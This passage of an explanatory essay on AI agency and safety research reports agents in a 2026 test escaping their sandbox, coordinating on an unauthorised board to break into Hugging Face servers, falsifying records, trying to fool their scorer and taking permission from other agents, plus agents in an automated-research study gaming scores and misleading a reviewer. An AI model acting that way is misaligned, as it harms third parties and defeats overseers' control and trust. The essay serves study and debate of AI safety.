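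Some computer scientists reply that tools and agents will specialise instead of competing. They argue that most of a language model's ability comes from pre-training, and that developers can add a fairly thin layer that acts on its predictions. If that is right, the most expensive part of an AI can remain a tool. But other people can easily turn that tool into an agent, and companies have done this with their own models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says companies do this because users want agents. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, so a company might give its AI some agency without intending to.

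The AI products sold so far partly support both sides. The first language models to reach a mass audience mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky expected software to do. But companies soon gave the models tools and longer tasks, and customers bought those versions too.

### Scientist AI

In the 2019 exchange, Yoshua Bengio had worried that powerful agents would exploit flaws in their objectives. He returned to the idea of a tool in 2025, when he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain, and would not learn to imitate it or to please raters.

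Scientist AI would not settle on a single theory. It would estimate how probable each one is and average their answers:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the folder holds only temporary files, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. The other is that it also holds a customer's backups, and then the chance is 60%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 6.1%. A system that relied on the likelier theory would have reported 0.1%.

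Bengio proposes two main uses for the system. Scientists could ask it for hypotheses and explanations, which would preserve much of AI's value for research. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents, blocking any action whose chance of harm exceeded a limit. With a limit of 1%, it would stop the agent from deleting the folder.

Yudkowsky's objections apply to the first use. Training the system on existing data should help, because the training then doesn't reward it for making its forecasts come true. But a laboratory would want to keep training it on new results, including some from experiments the system had recommended. People would also have to be able to check its explanations. A customer who wants an agent to run the experiments will not be satisfied with a list of hypotheses, however good.

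The guardrail is less open to that commercial objection, because the customer still gets an agent. It resembles the permission filter from the opening section and has the same drawbacks, though it should estimate the danger better. It also has to predict what the agent's plans will do, which may be nearly as hard as making the plans. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with close to $30 million in donations.

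### How much agency do buyers want?

Customers may not want the kind of agent that the worst scenarios require. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes a system that tends to bring something about from one that takes every opportunity to do so. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, while a perfect maximiser of that aim might upgrade the house, fund heating research and build a mining empire to pay for it. Grace uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that usefully push towards a goal but are even less like maximisers than people are. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules, without searching for strange new ways to make houses tidy.

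People who want a warm room don't want a mining empire along with it. If strong maximisers tend to cause expensive surprises, buyers have a reason to prefer milder systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace still expects buyers to choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the buyer.

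Let *g* be an agent's degree of autonomy, from 0 to 10. Suppose the agent brings its buyer a benefit of 12*g*, does *g*² of harm to the buyer and does another *g*² of harm to strangers. The buyer wants to maximize 12*g* − *g*², so she chooses 6 and gains 36. But the strangers lose 36, which cancels her gain. The best level for everyone combined is 3, where the total gain is 18. In this example, the buyer's preferences keep autonomy below the maximum, but at twice the best level.

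Time limits can also reduce the danger. In Grace's example, a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game raising money for better chess training. Beren Millidge similarly points out that nobody would pay for planning over billions of years. Some safety researchers add that developers don't yet train models on year-long jobs. They expect training on shorter jobs to produce models that seek immediate rewards and have no ambitions for the distant future.

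These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary products will try to take over the world, but they are less reassuring about smaller harms, since a system doesn't need a distant goal to break into somebody else's computers. In one of the futures Grace sketched in 2022, customers mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and only a small part of the economy uses strong agents. But demand for agents has grown a great deal since then.

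### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI can exploit flaws in software. It wanted to know what the models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' systems have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around both restrictions, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, was mainly responsible.

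OpenAI let investigators from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems) and Redwood Research (a safety research group) examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. An agent set up the board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help with a task that could not be solved, and by 11 July most of the discussion was about the attack. Because this happened within days, a limit on planning beyond a month would have made no difference.

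The agents' motives are less clear than they first seemed. Early on, Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August account still calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver. This sort of behaviour is called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. But METR points out that within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the answers. After reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached each answer, so they wanted to learn how it worked in order to fool it.

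METR classified the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts were the main reason for about 30. METR relied on AI agents that often made mistakes, and had little time to check their classifications. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, the model that accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. METR's account differs from OpenAI's mostly in emphasis, since both describe agents trying to cheat.

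OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent found an answer. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents often recognised that they had gone too far. METR quotes one agent's reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server." A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But METR found that such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. This supports Cotra's prediction that a model can understand what people want and still do whatever seems likely to score well. Her prediction of a takeover isn't supported, because when the agents tried to falsify their records, the reasoning METR saw was always about deceiving an automatic scorer, and most of their larger plans failed.

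The agents don't fit Grace's category of weak pseudo-agents well, because they kept finding strange new routes to their goal. They weren't consistent maximisers either, since they interfered with one another's work and some abandoned their original tasks. Their incoherence limited what they achieved, but they still got into Hugging Face.

### Persistence and coordination

Customers want an agent that keeps trying when its first attempt fails, but OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved.

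A persistent agent can be worth paying for even when most of its extra attempts fail. Suppose an agent at first fails at 20 of a customer's jobs, but would complete 4 of them if it kept trying. A finished job is worth $300, and continuing costs $45 of computing per job. Continuing with all 20 costs $900 and earns $1,200, so the customer gains $300. In the other 16 cases, though, the agent is in the position that led OpenAI's agents to cheat. If it could recognise those cases and stop, the customer would save another $720, so she has a good reason to pay for this ability, which would also make the agent safer.

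Agents may still cheat when they recognise that a task is impossible, however. According to METR, many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks couldn't be solved. If an honest report of failure scores nothing, even a small chance of cheating successfully is worth more. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should make them more useful as well as safer, provided they don't learn to call every difficult task broken.

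Coordination is valuable for similar reasons. OpenAI trains and sells systems in which several agents divide up a job, and it believes this training led agents to communicate even in situations where OpenAI had not allowed it. On the board, agents divided up the work and shared what they had found. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but help the others. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

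The agents' loyalty to one another is the trait a customer would not want. In OpenAI's example, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead because another agent had posted permission. An employee who took orders from strangers like this would soon be fired. Suppose two rival law firms use agents that run on the same servers. If the agents started helping each other, they might let each firm read the other's files.

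### Was it also a product defect?

Much of this behaviour would make a product worse for any buyer, which supports the view that a badly aligned system is worth less. The agents spent days on an attack that gained them nothing, and some wrecked their own runs in the process. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. Earlier in July, heavy use by agents had also taken down one of OpenAI's own services.

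But cheating can also look like good work. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. A customer might also be pleased with the copy until the owner of the original sued. In a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and the training rewarded this. OpenAI thinks this training may have made the model more likely to probe systems during the July tests.

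The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to one unreleased model.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months before the break-in, and that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the messages meant.

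LeCun's complaint about badly designed sandboxes is therefore partly right. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but it is somewhat encouraging for those who, like Bengio, want a separate system to watch over agents.

When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to compromise the systems around them fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI could therefore remove most of this defect from its products without first changing the model's underlying tendencies. Its customers already had those protections in July, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without them.

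## Can safety research be separated from research that makes AI more capable?

The research behind OpenAI's plan to reward agents for recognising broken tasks could count as safety work or as product development, since it should make the agents both safer and more useful. People who do such research only to make AI safer may therefore also bring more powerful AI closer.

### How safety work can hasten danger

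RLHF is the main example. Paul Christiano, who posed the steering problem, began developing it in the mid-2010s, and it later helped make ChatGPT a success. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into doing terrible things. He thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still mention AI only briefly on their inside pages. Instead, customers and investors rushed in. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without those systems there would be no nuclear threat, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

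Safety research can make a system less likely to cause a disaster but also make a company more likely to release it. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if released, and research cuts this to 2%, after which the company is certain to release it. The research cuts the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 2% if the company would have released the system anyway, but raises it from zero to 2% if the company would otherwise never have released it. If the chance of release without the research was 20%, the research leaves the overall chance of disaster unchanged, because 20% of 10% is 2%.

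Nielsen describes a dilemma for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously. They can do practical alignment work, because people may have no other chance of building safe systems, or they can refuse, because the work speeds up a probably bad outcome and improves the odds very little. Those who refuse also lose the quick feedback that comes from working on real systems, and researchers who only theorise can easily fool themselves. Nielsen wrote that he was "genuinely torn".

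Nielsen later became more critical. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that alignment is only a means to safety, and that pursuing it too single-mindedly can do harm, much as a swimmer with weak arms would be unwise to train like a weightlifter. He thinks the main danger is the destructive power that very capable AI would give to whoever used it, whether or not the AI obeyed. Other people can adapt the techniques behind a polite chatbot to build a less restrained one, or remove the restraints from the original. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

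Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make their products acceptable. They have much less reason to pay to stop the spread of dangerous technologies. He therefore suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere.

### The reply that capability advances anyway

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, takes nearly the opposite view in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. It argues that so much money is going into AI that more capable systems will come whatever safety researchers do. Since developers will most readily adopt safety methods that also improve their systems, it thinks researchers should look for such methods. Besides RLHF, AE Studio gives the example of rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer, and credits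 this with making OpenAI's o1 both better at hard problems and harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

RLHF's commercial success shows how much an alignment method can speed up the industry, as Nielsen says. But because every major AI company wanted the method, some company would probably have developed it before long for commercial reasons. If so, Christiano deserves less blame for the race that followed and less credit for the safer chatbots.

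The reply is weaker as a defence of all such research, because the pace of AI development is not fixed, as the pauses of 2026 showed. A safety method that speeds up the industry still leaves governments less time to negotiate, which is what Critch worried about.

Many techniques can make AI safer or more capable, depending on how engineers use them. One commenter on the essay describes a method for making an agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. The agent could check whether the action is ethical, or whether it will work and what it will cost. An engineer who had built one check could build the other with hardly any extra work. A company that used the method only for ethics would get a slightly slower agent, so the method would still carry a small alignment tax.

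In 2024, AE Studio published *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which included a survey of about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. The researchers rated statements on a five-point scale and predicted how their colleagues would respond. About 70% rejected the statement that alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities should not be done, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. They had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to advancing capabilities than their colleagues' answers showed.

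Both statements are easy to reject, however. Almost any alignment research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so agreeing with the first would mean giving up most of the field. RLHF is a counterexample to the second. A researcher could disagree with both and still think that much current alignment work does more harm than good. The sample may also be biased, since people who conclude that alignment research is harmful are less likely to keep doing it.

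AE Studio interprets the answers to mean that capabilities are advancing too fast for alignment research to affect their speed much. That may be right, but the survey statements didn't cover it, and AE Studio itself calls for a more precise follow-up. The same researchers were concerned about capabilities, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

### Judging research by the balance

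If much safety research also advances capabilities, researchers need a way to tell which projects favour safety. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose judging a project by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as reasoning and accuracy on typical tasks. They loosely call this balance a safety-capabilities ratio. When safety work improves general capabilities as a side effect, they call the improvement a capabilities externality.

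They give examples in both directions. Pre-training makes models more accurate, but also more robust and easier to monitor. A better model of the world makes an agent more capable and may help it avoid unintended consequences. They also suggest that planning further ahead could make a system more prudent, though OpenAI's persistent agents are a reason to doubt this.

In the other direction, a researcher may train a model to satisfy people's preferences in the name of safety. If those preferences concern tasks such as summarising and writing code, the training mostly makes the model more capable, because people prefer smarter assistants. Training a model to be truthful can have the same effect, because truthfulness includes accuracy, which is an ordinary capability, as well as honesty and calibration (being as confident as its record justifies). Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise safety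 researchers to concentrate on honesty and calibration.

A numerical example shows how their test works. Imagine a set of image-recognition models in which each extra 10 points of accuracy has usually come with 5 extra points at detecting anomalies, such as an image unlike anything in the training data. Three teams announce new methods:

| Method | Gain in accuracy | Gain in anomaly detection | Detection gain expected from accuracy alone | Extra safety |
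|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Larger model with special training | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Special training only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each team could truthfully report better anomaly detection, but the first team's improvement is no more than the usual trend would predict. The second team has improved the balance between safety and capability, but it has also produced a more capable model. The overall effect on safety is unclear because greater capability can help or harm it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that cautious researchers aim for the third kind of result. They found that in practice anomaly detection usually improves with accuracy, but that researchers can also improve it with little effect on accuracy.

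A literal ratio of safety to capability would be a bad guide, because a researcher can raise it by making a model less capable. The short refusals that Huang and colleagues tested would have scored well, even though they halved the model's reasoning score. A method that adds only safety may also go unused, because developers have no commercial reason to adopt it.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build such models. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives this reply some support, since METR and Redwood Research learned a lot from transcripts of agents they had not built. Another objection is that a well-meaning laboratory should try to build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks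 and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and think the money needed to compete might do more good if spent on safety. They also accept that safety work could create a false sense of security.

### Comparing safety tests with capability tests

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to check whether common safety tests measure anything distinct from capability. The resulting study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), first combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language into a single capabilities score. The researchers put the tests on the same scale, with the average model at zero, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this combination captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat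 models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

They then ranked the models by capability and by their result on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. (The formula assumes no ties.) For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%. Ren and colleagues also calculated correlations with the computing used to train each model, where they knew or could estimate it. They scored every safety test so that a higher result is safer:

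| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
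| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. They conclude that around half of the safety tests largely measure capability. On the tests with strongly negative correlations, more capable models tended to do worse. For WMDP this is almost inevitable, because greater knowledge of biology usually includes greater knowledge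 of dangerous biology.

Whether a safety measure tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. Take two perfectly calibrated models, both with a calibration error of zero. One is 60% confident in each answer and right 60% of the time, and the other is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The second looks much better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Among real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error.

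### What a high correlation shows

A company can expect to improve its result on a safety test that correlates highly with capability just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing to advertise such an improvement as progress on safety. They criticise Google DeepMind for using one part of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure. The questions in that part give enough information to work out the answer, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%. The test's creators had included it for comparison with the part that measures bias.

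A property can be important even when the correlation is high. For example, a model that misunderstands fewer instructions will probably cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues argue that such a property will tend to improve as models grow, so safety researchers would do better to work on problems that growth won't solve. This is good advice if the test measures the property well, but a test can miss the very cases that stay dangerous.

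Because the correlation uses ranks, it also doesn't measure how safe the most capable model is. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, score 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 out of 100 on safety, the correlation is 100%, but the most capable model falls 45 points short of a perfect score. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at how steeply safety rises with capability.

A correlation across models also doesn't show that researchers can't change one property without the other. Taller people generally weigh more, but a person can gain weight without growing taller. Similarly, a researcher can train a single model to be more truthful without making it better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues know this, but they expect the pressure to report good numbers to weaken any custom of keeping the model fixed.

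*Safetywashing* seems too harsh on scalable oversight, which is research into how people can supervise AI on work they can't fully check themselves. It reports a 77.7% correlation between models' capability and their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But GPQA's creators wrote the questions for experiments on whether people can get the truth from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's own score on the questions will reflect its knowledge. The relevant measure is how much more accurate the people in such experiments become, which the study didn't test.

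The weak correlations are also quite uncertain. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, one time in 20. Many of these models came from the same few families, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. This makes it hard to tell whether the more capable models were really worse at resisting human-written jailbreaks.

Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory, with its long verbal arguments, is a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their results do show that intuition can be a poor guide to what a test measures. But one of their results fits fairly well with Bostrom's old verbal argument that a machine could know moral truths without acting on them. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS but tended to behave worse in the MACHIAVELLI games. Tests on 2024 models also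 can't show what much more capable agents will do.

### AI that does safety research

More capable AI could also help safety by doing safety research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic noted that its models already contributed to the development of their successors, and asked whether they could help alignment researchers in the same way. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy with little human involvement.

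A larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and reward hacking. They chose small open models that clearly had the fault in question. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings.

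The score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model whose score rose from 40% to 91% would have closed 85% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would get zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. Using the geometric mean made it hard to do well by fixing a fault on only some of the tests.

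For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Ren and colleagues had used some of the same tests, including MACHIAVELLI, so the agents showed that training can improve these scores without making the model larger.

However, the improvement probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their samples were so small that a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, and for five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be luck. Customers pay largely for a model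 that follows instructions, so these methods may reduce a model's value more than the word "preserving" suggests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would look about 13 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups of runs did about equally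 well.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, mostly an agent re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating the monitor caught produced a winning method, but it may have missed some.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the more encouraging result for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can help align the next, though the audit could detect only the faults it was designed to find.

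The study fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice that safety researchers can leave capability to others and use the results. But developers can also use the same agents to improve capability, where progress is often easier to measure, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly. In two days, an agent can try up to 96 methods if each test takes 30 minutes, but it can't finish testing even one if the fault appears only after a model has worked on a job for three days.
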